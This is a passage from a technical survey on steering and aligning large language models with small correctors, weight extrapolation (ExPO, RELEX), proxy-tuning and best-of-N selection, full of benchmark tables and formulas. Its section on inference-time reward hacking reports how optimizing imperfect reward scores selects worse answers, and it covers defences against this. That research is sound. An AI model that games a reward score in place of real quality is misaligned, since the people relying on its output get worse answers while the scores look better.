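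Each training example contains a question, the answer so far, the next sentence and a corrected version of that sentence. In one, the large model had to find the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. It wrongly converted the number to 2,989, and the corrected sentence worked through the powers of 12 to get 2,485. Both numbers leave a remainder of 5, so checking only the final answer wouldn't have revealed the mistake. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters wrote the corrections, so the doubts about Aligner's supervision apply here too.

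The paper's headline result is that a 2B corrector improved Llama-2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%. Both are net wins, as in the Aligner paper, and both come from round 7. The other rounds look quite different:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
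| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

In six of the first seven rounds, the judge found the corrected answers more harmful than the originals. Harmlessness then rose by 48 points in one round. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to overly long answers. A user would have to choose the number of corrections in advance, and the best number for one measure is a poor choice for the other. Lou and colleagues compare these results with scores of 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner. The comparison is loose because those scores exactly match the 2B Aligner's results on HarmfulQA, while Stream Aligner's test questions came from a different dataset.

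The mathematics results are steadier, with accuracy generally rising with the number of corrected sentences. An 8B corrector raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on 700 problems by about 3.5 points, and a 70B corrector raised it by only 3.6 points after 15 rounds. This suggests that the large model was still doing most of the mathematics. An 8B corrector raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 11.3 points, and a 2B corrector raised it by 6.1.

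Correcting one sentence at a time also suits live use better. Aligner cannot begin correcting until the whole original answer is written, and users wait ten times as long for the first word as they do with Stream Aligner.

### How often correctors spoil right answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can count how many answers a corrector fixes and how many it spoils. The Aligner paper reports small net gains from the 7B corrector on mathematics and code, such as 0.1% on the MATH test and 1.9% on programming for GPT-4. Stream Aligner also reports net changes, measured in accuracy. A net gain of 3.5 points could mean that the corrector fixed 4% of all answers and spoiled 0.5%, or that it fixed 14% and spoiled 10.5%.

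Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a fraction p of the answers were right to begin with, revision improves accuracy only when

correction rate > [p / (1 − p)] × corruption rate

To break even at 75% initial accuracy, a corrector's correction rate has to be three times its corruption rate. At 95% it has to be 19 times as high, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. This is a serious problem for small correctors, since the strongest models are the ones that most need outside supervision.

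Reitich tested one form of revision on 500 arithmetic problems by showing each of two models the other's worked solution before it solved the problem itself. On their own, Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right and Mistral 34.6%. With Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong. Its score would have fallen even if it had corrected all 81.

In the reverse case, the weaker model, Mistral, reads the solution from the stronger one, Llama, and writes the final answer, which is closer to how a corrector works. Mistral's accuracy rose to 85.2%, with seven more correct answers out of 500 than Llama got alone. That difference is too small to show that the pair is better than Llama, but Mistral evidently copied most of Llama's correct answers.

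Training can reduce the damage. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic writes a critique of a program, and the model that wrote the program then revises it. The critic is rewarded when the revised program passes its tests, so it learns without a stronger model's corrections. The researchers trained it on Qwen's own programs and then used it with GPT-4o, which solves 20.6% of the CodeContests programming problems on its own, compared with Qwen's 7.9%.

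| Final answer by | After reading | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's solution | 40% | 27% | 83.8 → 67.4 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's solution | 80% | 6% | 34.6 → 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critique by untrained Qwen | 4% | 19% | 20.6 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | Its own critique | 3% | 9% | 20.6 → 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | Critique by CTRL | 6% | 12% | 20.6 → 23.0 |

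With CTRL's critiques, GPT-4o broke a larger share of its correct answers than it fixed of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose, reaching 25.5% after five rounds of critique and revision, because four fifths of the initial answers were wrong. On easier programming problems, where GPT-4o started at 77.7%, one round added only 0.2 points, and on a third benchmark the untrained critic helped more than CTRL did. These results are cleaner evidence than Aligner's that a weaker model can help a stronger one, but GPT-4o wrote the revisions itself and could ignore bad advice, which the user of a corrector can't do.

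For comparison, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured two revision methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of difficult questions. The first corrected 41% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right answers wrong, while the second had rates of 47% and 4.5%. By Reitich's formula, these methods would stop improving accuracy once initial accuracy passed about 84% and 91%, respectively. No one has published these two rates for Aligner.

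*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the most direct recent test, found that having a weaker model review a stronger one's answers lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Some of the harm came on questions where the two models had agreed before the review. Choosing between the models' separate answers worked better than letting the weaker model rewrite the stronger one's. One selection procedure scored 1.2 points higher than the stronger model alone, and a perfect one would have scored 7.5 points higher, because the weaker model correctly answered some questions that the stronger one missed.

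Fu and colleagues avoid much of this danger by having an automatic checker decide when the corrector acts. The checker tests the large model's program, and the half-billion-parameter corrector receives only programs that fail. With this arrangement, the share of valid Ansible programs rose from 25% to 92.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 45% to 94% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fu and colleagues trained the corrector using the checker and comparisons with reference programs. The faulty programs in the training data came from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

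However, repairs that make a program valid don't necessarily make it correct. For GPT-5.4 mini, the repaired Ansible programs were slightly less similar to the reference programs than the originals were. Over 99% of the database queries were already valid, and the corrector left both large models' scores on functional tests unchanged, at 67.6% and 70.9%. When Fu and colleagues rewarded only validity, 99% of the repaired Ansible programs passed the checker, but their similarity to the reference programs fell from 0.35 to 0.21.

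## Extrapolating from weaker checkpoints, tested by benchmark scores

ExPO extrapolates a model's weights from two of its checkpoints and, unlike the other methods, involves no small model. The paper that introduced ExPO first appeared in April 2024 with a title describing the method as "weak-to-strong", but the version published in July 2025 is titled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*.

### The formula and the argument for it

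Let θ₀ be a model's weights after supervised fine-tuning and θ₁ the same model's weights after preference tuning. The extrapolated weights are

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Suppose preference tuning moved one weight from 0.020000 to 0.020006. With α = 0.5, ExPO extends that change by half, to 0.020009, and extends every other weight's change by the same proportion. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* reports that DPO changed a typical weight in one 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model by about the same amount, 0.000006, which is roughly a thirtieth of the change from the fine-tuning before it.

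The argument for the method relies on these changes being small. Let ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so going further in the same direction should keep raising the score at the same rate:

ω(θ₂) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α[ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)]

If preference tuning improved the model, the bracketed term is positive and the formula predicts a further improvement. To check this, the team mixed the weights of several preference-tuned models with those of the fine-tuned models they started from. The mixtures generally scored between the two original models and improved as the preference-tuned model's share grew.

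That check covers only the line between the starting and trained checkpoints, while ExPO goes past the trained one. Extrapolation helps only if training stopped short of the best point in that direction. Suppose the score is 1 at the start, 9 after training and 10 at its peak, which is 1.5 times as far from the start as the trained checkpoint. If the curve is a parabola, α = 0.5 reaches the peak, α = 1 brings the score back to 9, and α = 1.5 lowers it to 6. The straight-line formula predicts 13, 17 and 21. If training had already reached the peak, any positive α would make the model worse.

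The published results also fall below the straight line. A fifth of the usual DPO training raised the Zephyr model's average reward from 3.42 to 4.70. The formula therefore predicts a further gain of 3.20 at α = 2.5, but the actual gain was 2.25.

Since the theory can't determine α, the team found it by trial. Each candidate model answered 1,000 instructions, a separately trained reward model scored the answers, and the team kept the α with the highest average score. ExPO therefore uses information about preferences that ordinary training doesn't have. In an earlier version of the paper, the team tried to offset this by also training the comparison models on the preference data for the same 1,000 instructions. For the model given a fifth of the training, this raised the reward from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08. But the team still didn't use the reward model to improve the comparison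 models, for example by choosing their training settings with it.

### Twelve released models

The team applied ExPO to twelve models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, that their developers had already tuned with DPO or RLHF. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. These are six of the models, before and after extrapolation:

| Model | α | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Win rate corrected for length | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
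|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 | 62.6 → 59.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 | 61.3 → 62.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.72 → 7.80 | 27.1 → 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 | 67.3 → 59.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 6.85 → 6.87 | 14.0 → 28.3 |
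| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 5.17 → 5.26 | 30.4 → 31.2 |

(On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. The GSM8K scores come from an earlier version of the paper.)

The length-corrected win rate rose for all twelve models, by 2.1 points on average and 4.5 at most. Half of the gains are below two points, not much more than the sampling error, but gains in all twelve models are unlikely to be due to chance. The uncorrected win rate rose by 4.4 points on average, so about half of the improvement disappears once the benchmark corrects for length. Seven of the models did best at α = 0.5, the highest value tried, and might have gained more at higher values.

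Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, changed by less than a point, and TruthfulQA scores rose for every model. On GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, the Llama model lost nearly 8 points, while two Zephyr models gained 14 and 16. Jumps that large probably have more to do with how the models present their answers than with their arithmetic.

The team acknowledges that ExPO usually amplifies the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that often comes with preference tuning. In their partly trained models, DPO had raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered GSM8K scores, and extrapolation strengthened both effects. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found a similar drawback with a related method. Going twice as far as ordinary alignment barely changed the grade for the first turn of a conversation (8.56 to 8.51) but lowered the grade for the second from 7.39 to 7.06.

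### Stopping training early

ExPO can also replace part of the training. In a controlled experiment, the team trained the Zephyr model with DPO for 10%, 20% and 40% of the usual 478 steps, then extrapolated from each checkpoint.

| Share of DPO training | Corrected win rate | Best α | Corrected win rate with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | – | – |
| 10% | 10.4 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
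| 40% | 14.6 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 0.3 | 20.2 |

With a fifth of the training, the extrapolated model scored four points higher than the fully trained model without extrapolation. It also scored slightly higher than the fully trained model with extrapolation, but that difference is within the sampling error. The shorter training and the search for α took about 3 GPU-hours in total, compared with 12 for full training.

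The team suggests that longer training teaches the model more accidental features of the data, such as a preference for length, which makes the direction of the weight change less useful. The reward after extrapolation fits this explanation, falling from 6.95 to 6.75 to 6.52 as training increases from 20% to 40% to 100%. The win rates fit less well, because they drop to 16.6 and then rise to 20.2. Each row reports one training run, so some of this pattern may be noise.

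A checkpoint with a low reward can still give the best result after extrapolation. With AdaGrad, a slower optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) than the usual one, the partly trained model had the lowest reward of the three optimizers tested, 3.42. Extrapolation with α = 15 then raised it to 6.25, the highest of the three. In contrast, a second pass over the same training data raised the reward before extrapolation from 4.37 to 4.93, but extrapolation then added only 0.13. After a third pass, even the smallest α tried brought no improvement.

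Performance can also drop sharply just above the best α. For the model with 40% of the training, α = 0.5 gave the highest reward, but α = 0.6 was worse than no extrapolation.

### Amplifying a preference for length

Extrapolation multiplies everything that preference tuning changed, because α scales the whole difference θ₁ − θ₀. In the training data for these experiments, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so DPO can train the model to favor longer answers. After a fifth of the training, the model's answers averaged 294 tokens. Extrapolation increased this to 567, far longer than the preferred answers.

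To study the effect of length, the team trained more models on the pairs with the largest length differences first. The "random" rows are for models trained on the ordinary mixture.

| Share and order of training data | Reward (tokens per answer) | Best α | Reward (tokens per answer) with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 3.59 (262) | 8.0 | 5.82 (541) |
| 10%, largest length differences first | 4.62 (770) | 0.2 | 4.69 (810) |
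| 20%, random | 4.37 (294) | 2.5 | 6.08 (567) |
| 20%, largest length differences first | 5.05 (748) | 0.4 | 5.11 (875) |
| 40%, random | 5.30 (407) | 0.5 | 5.80 (594) |
| 40%, largest length differences first | 4.90 (671) | none | – |

After 10% and 20% of the training, the length-biased models had higher rewards before extrapolation, but extrapolation barely improved them. The team concludes that the bias had degraded the direction of the weight change. This is plausible, but the biased training may instead have moved the weights further along a usable direction, leaving less room for extrapolation. The paper doesn't report how far the weights moved, and that distance would help distinguish the two explanations.

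The reward model may favour long answers, since it scored the biased model's 770-token answers higher than the ordinary model's 262-token ones. If so, choosing α with it also favours length. The rewards in this table also come from the same 1,000 instructions and reward model that the team used to choose α, so a reported gain can't be negative. The same applies to a test on models tuned with seven other preference methods, where ExPO raised the reward in 13 of 14 cases by between 0.02 and 0.71, so the smallest of those gains mean little.

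### Where extrapolation fails

ExPO usually failed when θ₀ was a base model and θ₁ its supervised fine-tuned version. Some of the resulting models could hardly end an answer, or inserted formatting markers in the wrong places. The team says this is because fine-tuning changes the weights too much for the straight-line argument to hold. ExPO also failed on Storm-7B, a model trained with three rounds of DPO, which collapsed at α = 0.1. The team suspects that Storm-7B had already overfitted to the reward model used in its training.

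Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, had more success with base and fine-tuned pairs. They fine-tuned four base models on 52,000 instructions and extrapolated from two checkpoints of each, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. Average scores rose for seven of the eight checkpoints, by up to 3.3 points. However, they chose α using the same benchmarks they report, and each of the largest gains came mainly from one benchmark. For example, one Qwen2-7B checkpoint improved from 41.6% to 58.3% on GSM8K, which accounts for its entire average gain. Extrapolating from a base model evidently doesn't always cause collapse, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

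Applying the formula to models with separate training histories is a more basic problem. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would then give large differences even though the networks behave identically, and adding a multiple of those differences would scramble the network. This makes the formula meaningless for models built on different base models, even if they are the same size. Two models tuned separately from one base are less mismatched, but their difference mixes the effects of two training runs and may not necessarily point towards better alignment.

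A study of simulated driving, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), also shows that the choice of starting point matters. Extrapolating directly between a model of realistic traffic and one of dangerous traffic quickly became unstable. Extrapolation was much more stable when it added multiples of the weight changes from preference training.

### Later tests with reinforcement learning

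Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, independently tested ExPO on three Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They extrapolated after 15% or 20% of the training. Their own method, RELEX, uses every checkpoint up to that point, whereas ExPO uses only two. For each weight matrix, RELEX finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change in the weights, fits a straight line to the distance moved along it, and extends that line.

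| Accuracy on MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Full training | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

ExPO recovered between 79% and 87% of the gain from full training. Much of that probably came from the training before extrapolation, but the comparison doesn't include the unextrapolated checkpoints. When RELEX extended the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training only from step 75 to step 100, accuracy was already 67.8%, about the same as ExPO's.

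RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models, and Wei and colleagues attribute its advantage to discarding random movement that extrapolation would otherwise magnify. But RELEX also fails when it extrapolates too far. Extrapolating the 8-billion-parameter model from its first 50 steps to step 400 gave a score of 86.2%, but extrapolating to step 1,000 gave 22.7%, far below the base model. Observing more steps doesn't reliably prevent this, because for the 4-billion-parameter model a longer window led to an earlier decline. These results all come from one family of models and one type of task.

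Extrapolation works here because the weights follow a fairly straight path. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path during reinforcement learning. For over 70% of the weights, the line explained more than 70% of the variation (R² above 0.7). In supervised fine-tuning, R² was typically about 0.4, which may be another reason ExPO has trouble with pairs of base and fine-tuned models.

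They attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. A single reward for the final answer gives little information about individual tokens, so most of what the model learns from any one answer cancels out over many updates, and only the most frequent successful patterns accumulate. Adding random noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports this explanation. These findings do not show that DPO, which ExPO was designed for, follows an equally straight path.

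Wang and colleagues also limited the errors from extrapolating too far by alternating real training with extrapolation. With cycles of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, a model scored above 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, a 6.1-fold speedup. Reaching 40% required equal numbers of real and extrapolated steps, and the speedup fell to 1.6-fold.

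### Extrapolating away from unwanted behaviour

Extrapolation amplifies the differences between two checkpoints, so a developer can target one behavior by choosing checkpoints that differ in it. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used this to reduce how often a model writes programs that are correct but too slow. They trained two versions of the same starting model, one with a loose reward that tested programs only on small inputs and one with a strict reward that also tested them on large inputs. The loose reward encouraged slow programs. Moving the weights past the strict model, away from the loose one, made correct but slow programs rarer than training with either reward had. The method resembles DExperts, which steered a model away from a deliberately toxic "anti-expert", but it changes the weights instead of the next-token scores.

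At one setting, the extrapolated model's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on problems that both solved. However, as fewer programs failed for being too slow, more gave wrong answers, so the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly the same over a moderate range of extrapolation. With stronger extrapolation, that share fell because the model often ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, though the smaller model's results were stable over a narrower range.

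*PEO* (2025) balances helpfulness and harmlessness with two extrapolation weights, which a user can adjust without further training. The best values were 0.75 and 0.50 for both Llama models listed.

### Moving weights compared with adding scores

ExPO and proxy-tuning both take the difference between a model after tuning and before it, and add more of that difference. If the weight change is small enough, the logits z also change almost linearly, so

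z(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ z(θ₁) + α[z(θ₁) − z(θ₀)]

where Δ = θ₁ − θ₀. The left side is weight extrapolation. The right side is a proxy-tuning sum in which one model serves as both the model being steered and the pair, with α in the role of the steering strength. For larger changes the two sides can differ.

Neither moving the weights nor extrapolating the scores is clearly better in general. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches using two checkpoints of the same model. Moving the weights gave 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2% on MATH for the three Qwen models, while extrapolating the scores gave 64.9%, 79.2% and 81.8%. Wang and colleagues had better results with score extrapolation in a different set-up, where it beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks and raised the average from 44.8% to 46.7%.

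Their practical requirements are easier to compare:

| | Weight extrapolation | Proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Two checkpoints from the same model's training | The large model's logits and a small pair with the same vocabulary |
| Training the large model first | At least some | None |
| Models run for each token | One | Three |
| Changing the strength | Build new weights | Change λ at any token |

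Extrapolated weights work with ordinary high-speed software, and each answer takes the same compute as before unless its length changes. The search for α needs only two graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even for a 70-billion-parameter model.

ExPO can't use a small model to improve a large one because their weights don't correspond one-to-one. A developer who has tuned only a 7-billion-parameter model can use it to steer a 70-billion-parameter model by proxy-tuning, but would have to start tuning the larger model itself before using ExPO.

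## Experiments on when guidance by small models fails

Weight extrapolation makes a model worse when α is too high, and guidance by small models has a similar limit. Some of the risk comes from what the small pair has learned, since the same arithmetic can either add the effects of safety training to a large model or weaken them. But guidance can also fail when the pair has learned exactly what its developers intended.

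### Searching too hard

Because no score measures quality perfectly, some answers score higher than they deserve, and a method that keeps the highest-scoring of many answers tends to select them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

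Suppose a score ranks a large model's answers correctly, except that the top 1% are worthless, perhaps because they repeat a phrase that raises the score. Let the quality of every other answer equal its place in the ranking, from 0 to 0.99. If the software samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer's average quality is N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N + 1).

| Answers sampled (N) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 64 | 256 |
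|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average place in the ranking | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average quality | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Searching over a few answers helps a lot because it rarely turns up a worthless one. With 64 answers, nearly all of the benefit is gone. With 256, the selected answer is far worse than a random one, even though the score keeps rising as the number of answers grows.

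In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed gold reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they selected outputs more strongly by the trained models' scores, the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the reward model was much smaller than the model generating the answers. They generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and used 44-million-parameter reward models to select among them. The reward models were trained on a gold model's preferences, with noise in a quarter of the labels in some runs. In some cases, the gold reward peaked and then fell as the number of answers grew. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the best policy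 was to skip selection.

They also present a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-N samples more answers. If this always held, a developer could raise N until quality fell and then stop. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose an answer is good only if its score is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 59% of the time with one sample, 37% with three, 71% with 25 and 37% with 100. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later peak. Best-of-N does have at most one peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is probably the usual case.

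*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the decline on questions with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a public reward model picked one. The paper also tested a defence called caution, which lowers the score of unusual answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With caution, best N | With caution, N = 512 | Caution penalty alone, N = 512 |
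|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution trains a second network on the writer's ordinary answers to arithmetic questions. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations for each answer. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those it trained on and poor for strange ones, so the prediction error measures strangeness:

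cautious score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also did not use the required format for the final answer, which is probably why the second network predicted its activations poorly. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A more elaborate second network predicted the activations more accurately but gave slightly lower accuracy on the questions, because it could also predict the activations for unusual answers.

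Another defence is to select less aggressively. Khalaf and colleagues pick an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score), so they don't always choose the highest-scoring answer. They simulated a score that was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With λ chosen well, this rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. But choosing λ or N requires knowing the true quality of a sample of answers, which the developer might get from an expensive judge.

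*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size. It introduces a method that accepts or rejects answers at random, with a penalty for moving far from the generating model's usual output, and proves that this method's performance doesn't degrade as N grows. Experiments on GSM8K supported these results. However, Yu and colleagues point out that the method often fails to beat best-of-N when N is well chosen.

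The same paper shows that no selection method can fully escape a bad score. For any method, there are cases in which the result falls short of a target by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward's average squared error on the writer's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare the target's answers are in the writer's output. Rare, excellent answers are the hardest for an imperfect score to identify. If the target is to produce only answers from the writer's best 1%, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.1, more than twice the error.

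All these measurements use reward models, but a small pair's log-probability difference is also an imperfect score, and weak-to-strong search can optimize it very strongly. Keeping the best of n samples shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of up to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16. A search that keeps the best of 16 five-token continuations does this 20 times in a 100-token answer, so the total can reach 37. Best-of-N would need more than 10¹⁶ whole answers to shift the distribution that far. Over-optimization may be why very short continuations gave worse summaries than intermediate ones in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, though the small pair's score may also be unreliable for very short openings.

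In tests of emulated fine-tuning, guidance raised reward scores but had little effect on win rates corrected for length. When the Tulu pair steered Llama-2-7B-chat, the average score from a separate reward model rose from 1.18 to 1.92, but the corrected win rate stayed at 10.1%. The uncorrected win rate rose from 10.3% to 11.6%, so longer answers may explain part of the gap between the reward and the corrected win rate. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the reward rose from 1.90 to 2.37, while the corrected win rate rose by only 0.4 points.

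Stronger steering can do similar damage. Hu and colleagues found that when their guide adjusted every token, raising the strength sometimes lowered the quality of Qwen3-1.7B's and Qwen3-4B's answers to general instructions. Stronger adjustments worked better when the guide intervened only where the large model was unsure. In the ThinkLogit experiments, raising the steering strength λ from 1 to 1.5 cut the AMC score by a third. None of these tests compared the small pair's own score with true quality as the search widened, so it is still unknown where quality peaks for small pairs.

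### Ratios of tiny probabilities

Steering can multiply a token's odds by 1,000 even when both small models give it a probability near zero, as in the earlier example, where the probability was 10⁻⁹ before tuning and 10⁻⁶ after. Such small probabilities are mostly noise, because training examples rarely contain tokens that unlikely in their context.

If the large model gives this token a probability of 10⁻⁵, steering with λ = 1 raises it to about 1%. A 1% chance matters because the software draws hundreds of tokens per answer from a vocabulary that can contain more than 100,000. If a stray token has a 1% chance of appearing at each step, an answer of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

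The support-aware gate, the rule that Yang and colleagues added, cancels these increases. Let Δ be the log-probability difference for a token. The gate replaces it with

- Δ, if at least one small model gives the token a probability of τ or more
- min(Δ, 0), if both give it less than τ

and the software adds λ times the result to the large model's logit. Yang and colleagues set τ to 10⁻⁴ and λ to 1. In the example, both probabilities are below 10⁻⁴, so the gate changes Δ from 6.9 to 0. If the two probabilities were the other way round, Δ would be −6.9 and the gate would leave it alone, since making an unwanted token even less likely does no harm.

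The gate has to use log-probabilities rather than raw logits. Adding a constant to one model's logits does not affect ordinary proxy-tuning, but it could turn negative differences into positive ones, and the gate treats the two differently.

Yang and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-4B-Base, guided by 1.7-billion-parameter models that they had trained by reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and instruction following. On 670 programming problems, steering beat the small tuned model only with the gate. In mathematics, steering beat both the large model and the small tuned model even without the gate, and adding the gate improved the score further. On instruction following, the gate made little difference.

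Programming may be especially sensitive because one stray token can stop a program from running, while a reader can often ignore an odd word in prose. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The evidence for the gate also comes from a single study of one model family, but the gate is easy to recommend because it needs no training and no extra model runs.

The gate also has a gap. It lets through a token with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, even though their ratio is the same 1,000. Stricter filters, such as the one in contrastive decoding, remove more tokens but can also block useful corrections.

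Training the guide for too long may make extreme ratios more common. Between steps 200 and 400 of training, the instruction-following guide's test score rose, but the median length of its answers fell from 152 words to 22, and the share with fewer than five words rose from 8% to 40%. The entropy of its predictions dropped from 2.4 to 0.09, so it usually gave one token nearly all the probability and each alternative very little. This makes its log-probability difference strongly negative for many reasonable tokens, and the gate leaves negative differences in place. Yang and colleagues used the guide from step 200 instead, even though its test score was lower.

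### Text the small models would never write

The large model influences the text that the pair of small models scores, so the text may contain a proof method or a phrase that neither small model would produce. The pair still returns a score, but the pair's tuning may never have covered anything similar.

Errors of this kind can compound. If one token in 500 leads the answer into unfamiliar text, an answer of 1,000 tokens has an 86% chance of getting there at least once. The pair's guidance is then less reliable, which makes another bad choice more likely. In chunk-level beam search, a mistaken score for the opening also still counts several paragraphs later, because the method scores the whole answer so far.

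The first version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* gives the clearest sign in a small pair of models that guiding the earliest tokens can hurt. Although the answers were thousands of tokens long, guiding the first 100 tokens as well as the rest lowered the AMC score by 11 points compared with guiding only the rest. On AIME 2025, the drop was only 1.3 points. Early guidance isn't always harmful, since Weak-to-Strong Decoding works by having a small model write the opening.

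Other evidence comes from scorers that aren't small pairs. Hu and colleagues compared their value model, which they trained to score unfinished answers, with two earlier methods that use a reward model made for finished ones. One of these, ARGS, applies the reward model directly to the unfinished answer. The other, Transfer Q*, looks several tokens ahead before scoring. All three steered Qwen3-1.7B at every token, and a separate reward model judged the results on 100 prompts from each test:

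| Guidance | Harmful requests | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.5 | 1.8 |
| ARGS | −3.5 | −9.6 |
| Transfer Q* | −4.5 | −2.9 |
| Value model | 16.3 | 5.5 |

Both earlier methods made answers to general instructions worse than no guidance did. The guiding models were the same size as the model they steered, so a lack of capability can't explain this. A more likely cause is that a reward model trained only on complete answers gives noisy scores to partial ones. A pair of small models has an advantage here because its score splits naturally into one term per token, but it has difficulty with text it didn't generate.

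Guidance can fail just as badly when the subject changes. In Yu and colleagues' tests on BigBench-Hard, the reward model chose correct answers only 1.7% of the time at N = 512. Picking the least unusual answer without using the reward gave 22.1%, even though the network that measured how unusual answers were had been trained only on arithmetic. A scorer's highest scores may be its least reliable on subjects outside its training.

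The natural remedy is to train the guide on the text it will score. Consistent proxy tuning and ThinkLogit-DPO both do a version of this, but it ties the guide to one large model. Consistent proxy tuning brought much larger gains, but its tests had fixed answer options, so there were no long answers in which errors could accumulate.

### How large a gap is too large?

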